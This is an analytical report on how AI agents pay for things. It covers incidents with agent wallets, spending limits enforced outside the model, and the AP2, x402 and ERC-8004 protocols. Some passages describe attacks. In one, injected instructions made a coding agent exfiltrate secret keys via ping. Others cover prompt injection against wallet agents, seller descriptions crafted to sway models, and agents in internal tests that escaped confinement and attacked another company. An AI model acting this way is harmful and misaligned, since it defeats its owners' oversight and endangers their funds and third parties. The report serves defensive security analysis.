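The AIXBT intruder apparently did not need to steal a key, because the agent signed transactions for anyone who gave it orders through the dashboard. With Grok's wallet, it is also unclear who could have given permission. Bankr said that authority over the wallet belonged to whoever controlled the X account, but the company behind that account had nobody in charge of the wallet, and the token's community negotiated over the missing money.

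Pash had told Lobstar Wilde to do as it liked with its wallet, so the agent exceeded no instruction when it sent the tokens. The transfer was far larger than intended. Even a generous cap on the size of a gift would have stopped it, but a check on authority alone would not have.

An agent can sign a transaction that its owners did not permit, which also affects anyone who accepts a commitment from the agent. Suppose the intruder at AIXBT had used the 55 ether as a bond in a deal with a third party. The contract would have locked up the deposit, and the third party would have had good reason to rely on it. But the money at risk would have belonged to the AIXBT team, which had agreed to nothing. The intruder would have decided whether to keep the terms without risking any money of his own.

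### What irreversibility cost

As far as anyone has reported, the blockchains worked as designed in all four incidents. No report identifies a faulty smart contract as the cause, and BeInCrypto rules one out in the case of Grok's wallet. Reversible payments would have helped some of those who lost funds far more than others.

AIXBT's team would have gained the most from being able to reverse a payment. They knew about the transfer within hours, when a bank might still have been able to recall a payment of that size. Neither The Block nor the AI Incident Database mentions any recovery, so irreversibility may have cost the team the full amount, about $100,000.

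The holders of DRB got most of their money back even though they could not reverse the transfer. If the Task Force is right, they recovered it because they had identified the attacker. Being unable to reverse the transfer cost them the disputed fifth, and they could easily have lost everything if the attacker had hidden his identity better.

Reversing the transfer would have recovered tokens that Lobstar Wilde could have sold for perhaps $40,000. It might also have ended the joke that brought in the trading fees, which by Pash's figures were well above the loss. Because the transfer was irreversible, the man with the sick uncle could sell the tokens without worrying that Pash would take them back. A seller who delivers goods to an agent also wants to know that the payment can't be reversed.

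In the OpenAI incident, reversing the payment would have returned worthless ether to an account that anyone could empty again. Someone would also have had to request the reversal, but OpenAI did not learn of the payment until 13 weeks later, and whoever had put the ether in the account may never have noticed it was gone.

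## Spending limits enforced outside the model

No software outside the agent refused the payment in any of the four incidents. Owners can now have such payments blocked in several ways. The account can be a program that rejects forbidden transfers, the company that holds the agent's key can decline to sign, or a seller and a card network can turn down a purchase that the user never authorised. These methods all work even when somebody has fooled the model, but they differ in who can change the limit and who can see it.

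### An account that checks its own payments

A smart contract can apply stricter rules to its balance than an ordinary Ethereum account can, but it cannot start a transaction by itself. *EIP-4337* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way for a contract to serve as a user's main account without changing Ethereum's own rules. The proposal, usually called ERC-4337, was still a draft in September 2025, although OpenZeppelin, a publisher of contract code libraries, describes it as widely adopted.

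Under ERC-4337, the account's code determines what counts as a valid signature, so an owner can register a second key with fewer permissions than the first. Developers often call this a session key because it usually expires after a set time.

An owner might keep 500 USDC, the most common dollar stablecoin in these systems, in such an account and give her agent a key that works until Friday. The key can only call the USDC contract's transfer function to pay three named data sellers, with limits of 20 USDC per payment and 100 USDC in total. The agent has already spent 60 USDC and is about to pay one of the sellers 12 USDC.

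Alchemy, a company that sells blockchain tools, breaks an ERC-4337 payment into five steps, which here would go as follows:

1. The agent's software writes the payment as a request to the account and signs it with the temporary key.
2. It sends the request to a bundler, a service that submits such requests to the blockchain and gets its costs back.
3. The bundler simulates the request to see whether it would succeed, then packs it with other people's requests into one transaction. The transaction goes to the EntryPoint, a shared contract that processes them all.
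4. The EntryPoint asks the account to validate the request. The account's code checks the key, the date, the function, the recipient and the amount, and compares the new total of 72 USDC with the limit of 100. The EntryPoint also makes sure that somebody will cover the network fee.
5. The EntryPoint calls the account again to make the transfer, then repays the bundler.

If a malicious web page leads the model to try to send the 12 USDC to a fourth address, the simulation fails and the bundler drops the request. If a bundler submits it anyway, the account rejects it in step 4. The wording of the web page makes no difference, because the account receives only the request. A thief who stole the temporary key would face the same rules and could at most pay the three sellers another 40 USDC before Friday. A thief with the owner's main key could take everything and rewrite the rules.

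The rules have to cover every way money can leave the account. Tokens such as USDC have an "approve" function, which lets another address withdraw tokens later. If the account's code limited transfers but allowed approvals, a deceived agent could give away the whole balance without making a transfer. The rules also have to cover fees. If the account pays them in ether, a cap that counts only USDC would not stop an agent from wasting the ether on thousands of pointless requests.

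### A wallet company that declines to sign

Several companies offer similar limits as a service. They keep the private key out of the model's reach, and their software checks each payment before it is signed.

Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026, according to Eco's *Coinbase Agentic Wallets Explained*. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* lists caps per session and per transaction, and automatic screening of transactions. What an agent can do also depends on how it connects. Through one set of tools, an agent can pay only for services that use x402, a protocol for charging for web requests. Coinbase says an agent using these tools cannot send money to arbitrary addresses or change its own limits. If the owner chooses the command-line version instead, Coinbase advertises that the agent can also send money to others and trade tokens.

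Restricting an agent to x402 services protects it less than restricting it to a list of approved recipients. Because x402 is an open standard, a thief could set up a service, persuade the agent to request a worthless page and charge the agent's maximum for it. Only the session cap would then limit the loss.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of AgentCore payments on 7 May 2026, as reported in Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* (2026). The service was still in preview in July, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. It works with wallets from Coinbase or Stripe's Privy. Before the agent can pay for anything, the developer opens a payment session with an expiry time and an optional budget. An example in AWS's *Create a payment session* allows $100 over 60 minutes. AWS denies further requests when the time or the money runs out.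 According to TechInformed, AWS says it enforces these limits in its infrastructure, which would prevent the agent's own code from overriding them.

A session budget doesn't cap what an agent spends in a day, because the developer can open another session. Twenty sessions of $100 would permit $2,000 of spending. AWS's command-line tool can open sessions automatically, with a default budget. AWS also supplies a plugin that lets an AI coding agent set up the whole payment system, including the session. If a developer lets the same agent open sessions and spend money, the agent can choose its own budget, so the limit is only nominally outside the model.

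Cloudflare, a network services company, announced its own wallets on 4 August 2026 (Roberts, 2026). In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper describes a main wallet for the account's owner and separate "Virtual Wallets" for agents, each with an allowance, a list of approved recipients and a maximum payment. He argues that tight limits give agents more freedom, because an owner worries less about an agent with $10 than one with $1,000, and $10 is plenty for trying services that cost a few cents. As of 19 August, customers could only reserve a name for a future wallet, which could not yet send, receive or hold funds.

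Coinbase's users can loosen the limits in the wallet's settings, and developers using AWS can open a new session with a larger budget. Cloudflare plans to let an account's administrator raise an agent's limit or approve a one-time addition of funds. Coinbase's rule that only the user can set limits stops the agent from changing them, but it may not stop Coinbase, because a company that runs the software applying a limit can presumably change that software.

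The settings therefore need as much protection as the money. Circle, the company behind USDC, offers agent wallets with caps per transaction, day, week and month, and emails the owner a code to confirm any change. This is a sensible precaution, but an agent with access to the owner's email could read the code and confirm a change itself.

Hiding the key from the model solves a narrower problem than the companies' advertising may suggest. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware protections for agents, notes that an agent's authority is mostly expressed in ordinary language, in its prompt and the conversation. Isolated hardware can keep a key secret, but the survey concludes that it cannot directly establish that the agent still understands what the user meant. A deceived agent can request a bad payment without seeing the key, and the company will sign if the payment is within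 the limits.

### Purchases that the seller and the payment network check

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. It adds checks by the parties on the receiving side of a purchase and works with ordinary payment cards as well as stablecoins. The latest version is 0.2. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google hands AP2 over to an industry association that writes open standards. The FIDO Alliance says that AP2 is one of the starting points for its payment specifications and that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing them.

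The protocol is built around mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two kinds. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, and to the merchant's payment processor. Either kind can be "closed", meaning that it authorises one particular purchase, or "open", meaning that it sets conditions for a purchase the agent will choose later. (The announcement on Google's developer forum, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, used the older names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.)

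When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs it. The agent then sends the details to AP2's "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code without a language model. There the user sees the goods and the price, confirms her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and approves the Checkout Mandate and the Payment Mandate. The agent takes the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token. The merchant receives the token with the Checkout Mandate and compares the mandate with the cart. Finally, the payment processor checks that the token is for this cart. Both mandates include a hash of the cart's contents, so a thief who copied the Payment Mandate could not use it to buy something else.

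A user who plans to be absent authorizes the purchase in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a limited-edition gold sneaker, women's size 9. The user signs open mandates for one pair from one named shop, for at most $200. The mandates expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. The agent later finds the shoes for $199, signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant checks the shoe and the shop, while the credential provider checks the price and the payee and would refuse a price of $201. A merchant unsure whether it can meet the conditions can require the user to return and confirm.

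The merchant has a reason to be lax because it wants the sale. If it let the agent buy a different shoe for $199, the credential provider probably wouldn't notice, because the Payment Mandate identifies the order only by its fingerprint. The Checkout Mandate should discourage the merchant from doing this, since it would show in a later dispute that the user had asked for something else.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that a model reads. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker and require ordinary code to do all the checking. However, one of their rules is addressed to the agent itself, which must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the last one, because it might otherwise buy the same thing twice. A deceived agent could break that rule, so it would be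 safer for the credential provider, which sees the payment requests, to enforce it too.

The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, and the shoe example accordingly writes $200 as 20000, but a second example has a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A check that confused the two units would strictly enforce a limit that was wrong by a factor of 100.

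In a dispute over the shoes, if the user was present, the mandates and receipts are good evidence that she approved this cart at this price. If she was absent, they show that she approved the conditions and that the agent chose a purchase that met them. Either record makes it hard for her to deny authorising the purchase, and hard for the merchant to defend a charge of $250. Neither record shows that the shoes arrived or matched their description, because the receipts record only that the merchant accepted the order and the payment went through.

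How much a signature proves also depends on whose key made it. AP2 allows a variation in which the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf, so the mandate is that company's statement that the user agreed. Version 0.2 specifies how to check the evidence but leaves it to others to resolve disputes, including who bears a loss.

### What a cap and a list would have stopped

A $500 cap on each transfer would have allowed the $300 gift that the agent Lobstar Wilde intended but blocked the one it made, which was worth $40,000 even at the recipient's selling price. A list of approved recipients would also have blocked the accidental gift, but it would have blocked all the agent's deliberate gifts to strangers too.

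A list of approved addresses would have protected Grok's wallet better than a spending cap, because the attacker was a stranger and the list would have blocked any transfer to him. A $500 cap on each payment would have stopped the single transfer of 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, but the attacker could still have emptied the wallet in 300 to 400 smaller transfers, perhaps by getting Grok to publish many requests at once. A limit of $500 a day would have stretched the same theft over 300 to 400 days, which is why Circle's daily and monthly caps are useful in addition to a cap on each payment.

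However, someone would have had to write Grok's list, and nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Bankrbot treated Grok's posts as commands. If it had accepted changes to the list in the same way, the attacker could have had Grok add his address and then request the money. According to a disputed report, he exploited a similar weakness by sending the wallet a membership token that expanded its powers. A limit offers little protection if an attacker can change its settings through the channel it is meant to guard.

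If the wallet holds anything other than a dollar stablecoin, a dollar cap also needs a price, which the account has to get from an oracle. Valuations of Lobstar Wilde's gift ranged from $40,000 to roughly $450,000, so whether a $50,000 cap would have stopped it depends on the price used. One risk is that an attacker could sell enough of a thinly traded token to push its price down, letting more tokens out under the same cap. To get all 52 million of Lobstar Wilde's tokens past a $500 cap, an attacker would have had to push the price down to one-eightieth of the price the recipient actually received, though a higher cap would have required a smaller drop.

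The owner could avoid the oracle by capping the number of tokens. A limit of 100,000 would have allowed the intended gift, roughly 50,000 tokens by one estimate, and blocked a transfer of 52 million. But if the token's price rose tenfold, the same limit would let the agent give away ten times as much value until someone lowered it. Coinbase, AWS and Cloudflare largely avoid this problem by building their payment services around stablecoins.

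An approved recipient can still cheat. In the earlier example, any of the three data sellers could take 12 USDC for an empty file, and the account would allow the payment because the seller's address is on the list. An approved exchange is riskier. An attacker could deceive the agent into using it to buy a worthless token that the attacker had issued, and the attacker would get the money even though his address was never on the list.

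### The case for distrusting the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes the general argument for these controls. An operating system lets a program request anything but grants only what the rules allow. The paper proposes treating the model inside an agent the same way, as an "untrusted component". This means that the system's safety should not depend on the model's good behaviour alone, not that the model is presumed to be malicious.

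The component that allows or blocks an action is called a reference monitor, and the validation code in an ERC-4337 account is a small example. It must check every relevant action, a requirement known as complete mediation. Leaving calls to the approve function unchecked would violate this requirement. The monitor must also resist tampering, and the model should have only the permissions its task requires.

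The paper applies these principles to eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Devin and Cursor. In one, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had exempted ping, a command that tests a connection. An attacker hid instructions in a code file that made the agent read secret keys and send them out inside the address lookups that ping performs. Exempting ping by name also allowed this use, which nobody had considered, much as approving an exchange can allow a purchase of worthless tokens.

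None of the eleven attacks was a theft from an agent's wallet, and explaining an attack in hindsight is easier than showing that the principles would have stopped it. Uchibeke's replayed contest is more direct evidence about payments, because a program outside the model blocked every transfer to a forbidden recipient.

Some of the models in Uchibeke's test made no forbidden payment even without the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that sturdier models reduce the number of successful attacks, but argues that they should not be the only barrier. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, and a model that refuses one version of a request may grant another. The paper also cautions against relying on a second model as the monitor, since an attacker can try to fool that one too. Adding a restriction to written rules outside the model leaves the old ones in force, whereas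 adding a sentence to a prompt may change how the model reads the rest.

A more worrying objection is that capable models will break out of whatever confines them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did so during internal tests and attacked the company Hugging Face. They had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which they used to make arbitrary internet requests. The paper responds that complete mediation was missing, because nobody had restricted what the package service would do for the agents. This diagnosis is correct, but one could say something similar after any escape, and it doesn't establish how often engineers will find every such path before the agents do.

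Payments are relatively easy to limit because each transfer has a recipient, an amount and a token that can be checked before it is signed. But the check covers only the wallets it controls. The OpenAI model that spent somebody else's test ether used a published recovery phrase, so a limit on a wallet of its own would not have stopped it. OpenAI would have had to restrict the model's network access.

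Someone also has to choose the right rules. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, classifies a poor decision that breaks no rule as a reliability problem, not a security violation. Lobstar Wilde's gift would be a reliability problem, because its owner had told it to do as it liked. The distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but the owner loses the same money either way. Owners often care about conditions such as "only if the data is worth it," which are hard to turn into code, unlike "no more than $500."

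### Why a limit does not bind its owner

An agent haggling over a dataset might truthfully tell a seller who wants $60 that its wallet will refuse any payment over $50. Under Cloudflare's plan, anyone who runs into a limit can ask a person with authority over the account to override it. A seller who knows this can tell the agent to request an override, and is then in effect bargaining with the owner.

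In AP2, the merchant may not know about the limit. The $200 ceiling in the shoe example is in the open Payment Mandate, which goes to the credential provider and the payment processor. The merchant's copy of the Checkout Mandate lists the shoe and the shop. This protects the user, since a shop that knew her ceiling could raise its price from $199 to $200. But hiding the limit also means that it gives the merchant no reason to lower its price.

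With a smart-contract account, the owner could do better by writing the code so that any increase in the limit takes effect only after seven days. A seller who needed an answer today could read the code and see that neither the agent nor the owner could raise the limit in time. This would resemble Schelling's example of a buyer's agent whose directors could not meet for months. The resemblance is imperfect because the code binds only one account, and an owner with another account could pay the remaining $10 from it. In Schelling's bet, a buyer who pays too much forfeits his $5,000, whichever account he pays from.

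Spending limits do even less for a seller who is worried about being paid at all. A limit caps how much can leave a wallet but doesn't guarantee that any payment will be made. The $100 budget in an AWS session is not a deposit, and Cloudflare's customers could freely withdraw funds from their main wallets. An AP2 mandate permits the agent to buy the shoes but doesn't oblige it to. The merchant's signature on the cart is closer to a commitment because it indicates that the merchant will fulfil the order, but no deposit backs it. A seller who wants assurance of payment needs to receive the money before delivering, or know that it is held where the owner cannot take it back.

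## x402: paying for a web request with a signed transfer

x402 lets a seller collect payment before delivering what an agent has requested. Coinbase released the protocol in May 2025 for purchases too small to be worth a card payment, such as a one-cent weather report. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use. That code had gone almost unused since the 1990s.

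Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* says that Coinbase and Cloudflare incubated x402 and that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, is now its steward. Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026) dates the move to the Linux Foundation to April 2026 and says that the new x402 Foundation has more than twenty members, including AWS, Anthropic and Circle. Separate companies still operate the services that process the payments.

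### From request to response

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, give the example of an agent that buys weather data for 0.01 USDC on Base. With the message formats that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent requests the data from the seller's server, as it would request any web page.
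2. The server replies with code 402 and a quote, which gives the price, the token, the blockchain, the address to pay and a time limit.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer 0.01 USDC to that address and sends the request again with the authorisation attached. The authorisation has a start time, an expiry time and, like an ordinary transaction, a serial number against reuse.
4. The server passes the authorisation and its own quote to a facilitator, a service that checks signed payments and submits them to the blockchain for sellers. The facilitator compares the two, checks the signature and the buyer's balance, and tells the server whether the payment looks valid. No money has moved yet.
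5. The server prepares the data.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation in a transaction and pays the network fee, and the USDC moves from the agent's wallet to the seller's.
7. The server sends the data with a receipt.

The agent needs no account with the seller, and no ether for fees. The whole exchange can take a few seconds.

Either side can withdraw without penalty until step 3. After that, the agent cannot take the authorisation back from whoever has received it, and the seller could have it settled without preparing any data. The sample authorisation in Wang and colleagues' paper is valid for only 106 seconds, but that is ample time to settle a payment.

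The buyer is not completely bound at step 3 either, because nothing locks the cent. The agent could spend it elsewhere between steps 4 and 6, and the settlement would then fail. Wang and colleagues compare the facilitator's check to the hold a bank places on a card customer's credit. The hold gives a merchant some assurance that the money will be there later, whereas an x402 seller has only the facilitator's report that the money was there when it checked.

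| The exchange stops after | Buyer's position | Seller's position |
|---|---|---|
| Quote (step 2) | Has lost nothing | Has lost nothing |
| Signed authorisation (3) or check (4) | May still have to pay until the authorisation expires | Has lost nothing |
| Preparation of the data (5) | May still have to pay until the authorisation expires | Has done the work without pay, but still has the data |
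| Settlement (6) | Has paid and received nothing | Has the money |
| Response (7) | Has paid and received a response, good or bad | Has the money |

Some servers release the data as soon as the facilitator has checked the payment, and settle afterwards. This removes the buyer's risk of paying and receiving nothing, but the seller goes unpaid if settlement fails.

### Why the seller is not committed

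The authorisation fixes an amount, a recipient and a period, but it doesn't describe the weather information being bought. Li and colleagues audited three software kits for building x402 services, including Coinbase's own, and found that none of them tied a payment to the specific resource the buyer wanted. Adding a description would help in a dispute over what the agent had ordered, but the USDC contract still could not withhold the payment, because no oracle supplies it with data on what the server sent.

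The seller quotes a price in step 2 but puts down no deposit that it could lose. If it keeps the cent and returns an error message or an empty file, the transfer stands. Only the prospect of further sales restrains a dishonest seller, and that matters much less to somebody who can reopen tomorrow under another name than to a business with regular customers. Designs such as A402 and the escrow in the Agent Commerce Protocol try to address this by making payment depend on delivery.

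Few buyers would bother with such protection for a single one-cent purchase. The danger is in repeated purchases, because a wallet capped at $100 could still pay for 10,000 empty files.

### Batch settlement

Settling each purchase separately also costs too much when purchases are very small. Wang and colleagues measured 119 million x402-related transactions on Base and Solana and found that settlement attempts had cost more than $202,000 in network fees. That averages about 0.17 cents per transaction, or a sixth of the price of a one-cent request.

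In May 2026 x402 gained a second method, batch settlement, which combines many small payments. According to Webeconomia, it makes prices below $0.0001 possible. The buyer deposits funds in an escrow contract. The agent then signs a voucher with each request, a message that entitles the seller to a stated total from the deposit. The total rises with every voucher, so the seller needs to submit only the latest one.

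Suppose an agent deposits $10 to buy data at one cent per request. Its first voucher is for $0.01, its second for $0.02 and its 300th for $3.00. Each time, the seller's server checks the signature and that the total has risen by a cent, without using the blockchain. If the agent stops after 300 requests, the seller submits the last voucher and collects $3.00, and the other $7.00 goes back to the buyer. At the average fee above, 300 separate settlements would have cost about 51 cents. The deposit, collection and refund take perhaps three transactions, so their fees come to a few cents at most, even if each costs several times the average.

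The running total also prevents double charging. A seller who submits the $3.00 voucher twice is still entitled to only $3.00. If the agent had instead signed 300 separate one-cent notes, the contract would have had to record every note the seller cashed.

Suppose the seller accepts the 301st voucher and sends nothing back. The agent loses one cent and stops signing. The seller gains that cent but cannot claim the remaining $6.99, and loses up to 699 further sales. If the seller instead delivers first and the agent then refuses to sign, the seller loses one cent's worth of data. In either order, the possible loss is the price of one request, however large the deposit.

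Schelling recommended the same device in his essay on bargaining. If two people have each promised a large donation on condition that the other gives too, they can give in small instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment. The method weakens towards the end, because a seller on the 1,000th request has no more sales from this deposit to lose by cheating, but the seller can then steal only a cent.

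The one-cent limit depends on how both sides behave. An agent that sends 50 requests at once, each with a voucher, risks 50 cents. If an agent doesn't notice that the answers are useless, it may keep signing vouchers until the whole $10 is gone. A language model could well make this mistake if the answers look plausible.

The seller has to collect its earnings before the buyer withdraws the deposit. The buyer needs some way to recover the deposit if the seller disappears, but a buyer who could withdraw at once could take back money the seller had already earned. Withdrawals are therefore usually delayed so that the seller can submit its latest voucher. A seller whose server was down for the whole delay could lose all $3.00. Collecting after every dollar would limit the loss to about $1 but add two transactions.

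Batch settlement gives the seller better assurance than the basic scheme because the agent can no longer spend the money elsewhere between the check and the settlement. The buyer gets no matching assurance, since the seller still posts no deposit. The buyer's protection is the ability to stop paying.

### Weaknesses in existing services

Two security studies show how far working systems depart from the seven steps. Li and colleagues made more than 25,000 payment requests, most of them on simulated blockchains, and also tested four public services that use Base's test network. Wang and colleagues set out eight rules that a safe facilitator should follow and sent altered payments to 15 facilitators that together handle 99 per cent of x402 transactions. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and the 49 violations amounted to 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

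Sellers can end up delivering without being paid. In the clearest case, Li and colleagues sent 1,000 copies of one payment at the same moment to a server that did not track which payments it had already accepted, and it returned the paid content 248 times. The blockchain correctly settled the payment once. The serial number protected the buyer from a second charge, but it could not stop the server from releasing the content repeatedly. The server can prevent this by recording each payment, together with the resource it was for, before releasing anything.

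Ordinary web caching produced a similar loss. Many sites use intermediate servers that store a page and give the copy to the next visitor. When nginx, a common program for this, was set to store responses, all 1,000 unpaid requests received content that someone else had bought. None did when the seller marked the response as private and not to be stored. The audited kits did not add this marking automatically, and one of the public test services had the same fault.

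Li and colleagues also measured what happens when a server delivers before the network has made the payment final. In their simulation, the payment later disappeared from the ledger in up to 5.18 per cent of requests. That result reveals little about real losses, because they had set the chance of such a reversal at about that level, 5 per cent. They could not estimate how often reversals happen on a public network. For Base, they recommend waiting for at least three further blocks on purchases under $1 and twelve on purchases over $10. In their tests, the longest wait raised the time to a final payment from 1.6 to 25.1 seconds.

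Facilitators' own checks also let some unpaid requests through. Wang and colleagues call this "free shopping" and rank it among the two most common practical risks. Their rules would require a facilitator to recheck a payment just before settling it, since the buyer's balance or the expiry time may have changed, and to report success only after the payment has met the relevant condition.

Conversely, a buyer can pay and receive nothing, even when the seller is honest. On one public test service, Li and colleagues had an outsider submit the buyer's authorisation before the seller's facilitator did. The transfer went through, but the facilitator's own attempt then failed and the server refused to deliver. The signature fixes the recipient, so the money went to the seller and the outsider gained nothing. The buyer had paid 0.0001 test USDC and received only another "Payment Required" response.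 The test showed that this failure is possible, but did not measure how often it occurs. Li and colleagues suggest tying each authorisation to the facilitator meant to use it. A seller could also check the blockchain for the payment before turning the buyer away.

The other common risk in Wang and colleagues' tests was that facilitators lose money when strangers make them pay for expensive or pointless transactions. Theft of assets was rarer but did more damage, and some of the busiest facilitators were vulnerable to it. The remedies are to cap the fees a facilitator will pay for any one purchase and to strictly limit its transactions to making the agreed payment.

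The maintainers of the 15 facilitators acknowledged the problems and supplied fixes, and Coinbase made changes. The ledger shows little sign that anyone had exploited the flaws on a large scale. Failed settlements had cost $5,800 in fees, under 3 per cent of the total. The researchers treat this figure as an indicator of risk rather than proof of attacks, since a failed transaction may be an accident. However, free deliveries leave no trace on the ledger, so they cannot be counted from it.

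Both studies mostly concern honest facilitators with faulty software. A dishonest facilitator could not redirect an authorisation like the one above to itself, because the buyer has signed the recipient's address. But it could falsely tell the seller that a payment had settled, and in Li and colleagues' simulation a server that relied on such reports went unpaid every time. The basic exchange imposes no financial penalty on the facilitator for a false report. Sellers can protect themselves by reading the blockchain directly, but this means doing part of the facilitator's job.

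### Choosing the wrong seller

Agents often find sellers through a catalogue, and a dishonest seller can try to influence the choice before any payment begins. Li and colleagues built a copy of such a catalogue that returned ten candidates for each query, and had MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.3 and Sonnet 4.5 choose among them. When the researchers added one seller with a description written to appeal to a model, the models chose it in 69 to 72 per cent of decisions, compared with the 10 per cent expected from random choice.

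They then tried Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one party controls but presents as independent. One ordinary fake seller won 27.5 per cent of decisions on average, and five together won 60.2 per cent. Five names on a list of ten would get half the choices by chance, so the number of fakes explains much of the second figure. The single tailored description, by contrast, did far better than chance. The fakes did worst among sellers of cryptocurrency data, where competition was densest and five fakes together won at most 20 per cent of decisions.

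The three models are no longer the newest, and later ones may be less easily swayed by sales pitches. Li and colleagues propose remedies that do not depend on this. They want catalogues to verify what sellers write about themselves, limit how much descriptions can affect the ranking, and make fake identities harder to create. The payment protocol cannot help, because money sent to a worthless seller is wasted even when the x402 payment works correctly.

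### How many payments, and how many by agents

In May 2026, Coinbase reported 169 million x402 payments. In September, *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, found 198.9 million settlements worth $52.7 million in total, or about 26 cents each. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that TRM Labs' rival Chainalysis published a lower figure, 138 million, in October.

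Usage had not fallen; the counts covered different blockchains. According to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, Chainalysis counted only payments on Base. Coinbase's total presumably covered more than Base, since it was higher than the count Chainalysis published five months later. Hodge included Solana and Polygon as well as Base, but counted only settlements through facilitators that TRM knew about, so payments through any others are missing.

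The choice of what to count affects dollar totals even more. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted every payment with the same technical form as an x402 payment and got $2.6 billion for August 2026, about 50 times Hodge's total for the entire period since May 2025. Nearly nine-tenths of this money passed through a single contract that moves funds between blockchains. Visa adjusted the total since launch down to about $15.0 million.

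An average of 26 cents also gives a poor idea of the usual purchase. A Turkish news report on the Chainalysis study, *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, says that more than 87 per cent of the payments on Base in the 16 months to September 2026 were between $0.0001 and $0.10. If the same was roughly true of Hodge's data, the other 13 per cent must have averaged at least $1.37 to bring the overall average to 26 cents.

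Settlement counts will become harder to interpret as batch settlement spreads. Dune's *Agentic payments*, a widely available dataset, has one row for each settlement on a blockchain. The agent in the earlier example could make 1,000 requests and appear in such a dataset once, so the count could fall even as use grows.

None of these totals measures how many buyers were agents. Any programmer can write a script that goes through the seven steps, and it leaves the same record on the ledger as a language model would. Hodge therefore worked by elimination, first removing addresses that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This excluded about half the money and left $25.62 million that looked like commerce.

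He then applied two tests to what remained. The lenient one accepted any payer whose payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict one also required the payer to have done this for months, and either to have paid more than one seller or to appear in a public registry of agents. By these tests, between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the $25.62 million (roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million) appeared to come from agents. Hodge puts their spending in 2026 at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict estimate much better.

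The range depends heavily on the requirement that amounts vary. Hodge assumes that an agent tries different services while a script keeps paying one price for one service, and he admits that this may miss agents built for a single purpose. An agent that only bought one-cent weather reports, for example, would fail both tests. A script could also pass the lenient test if it bought from several sellers at different prices. The range is best read as a rough estimate based on Hodge's stated assumptions.

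Still, other evidence also suggests that agents spend little. Bitquery uses a far looser standard than Hodge and attributes seven-tenths of August's payments to agents on Base and Polygon, but those payments totaled only about $57,000, or less than half a cent each. Hodge's breakdown by type of seller shows that much of the other money went into speculative tokens in late 2025, and that most of it went through a single payment contract in the first half of 2026.

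*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects to using settlement counts to measure adoption at all, because an interested party can manufacture them. At 0.17 cents in fees per payment, a company that sold to itself could add a million payments for about $1,700 and get back the money it paid for the sales.

Chainalysis is more optimistic, and takes a rise in repeat funding as a sign that people have moved beyond one-off trials. In its data, 70.6 per cent of wallets first funded in the third quarter of 2025 received more money within 30 days, and this rose to 89.3 per cent for those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. However, the company included only wallets that had made payments on at least two different days, which already excludes most one-off trials. The rise among the remaining wallets does suggest steadier use, but some of that use could come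 from scheduled scripts, whose owners also have to refill their wallets.

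## ERC-8004: public identities and ratings for agents

A dishonest x402 seller can reopen under another name. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for "trustless agents", gives buyers a public record to consult before they pay. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first version of *ERC-8004* in August 2025. The contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, counts more than twenty networks that now have them.

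### The three registries

ERC-8004 defines three registries, each a smart contract that keeps one kind of public record. The registries hold short entries and links, while longer documents are usually stored on ordinary web servers or file networks.

| Registry | On the blockchain | Elsewhere | Who may write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner, a link to its registration file and the wallet that receives its payments | The file, with a name, a description and the addresses of the agent's services | Anyone can register an agent; after that, only its owner and the operators the owner appoints |
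| Reputation | Each rating's value, up to two tags, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn it | An optional file about the task, which can include proof of payment | Any account except those of the agent's owner and operators |
| Validation | The validator's address, a fingerprint of the work and a score from 0 to 100 | The work and the evidence for the score | The owner or an operator requests a check; the validator they name answers |

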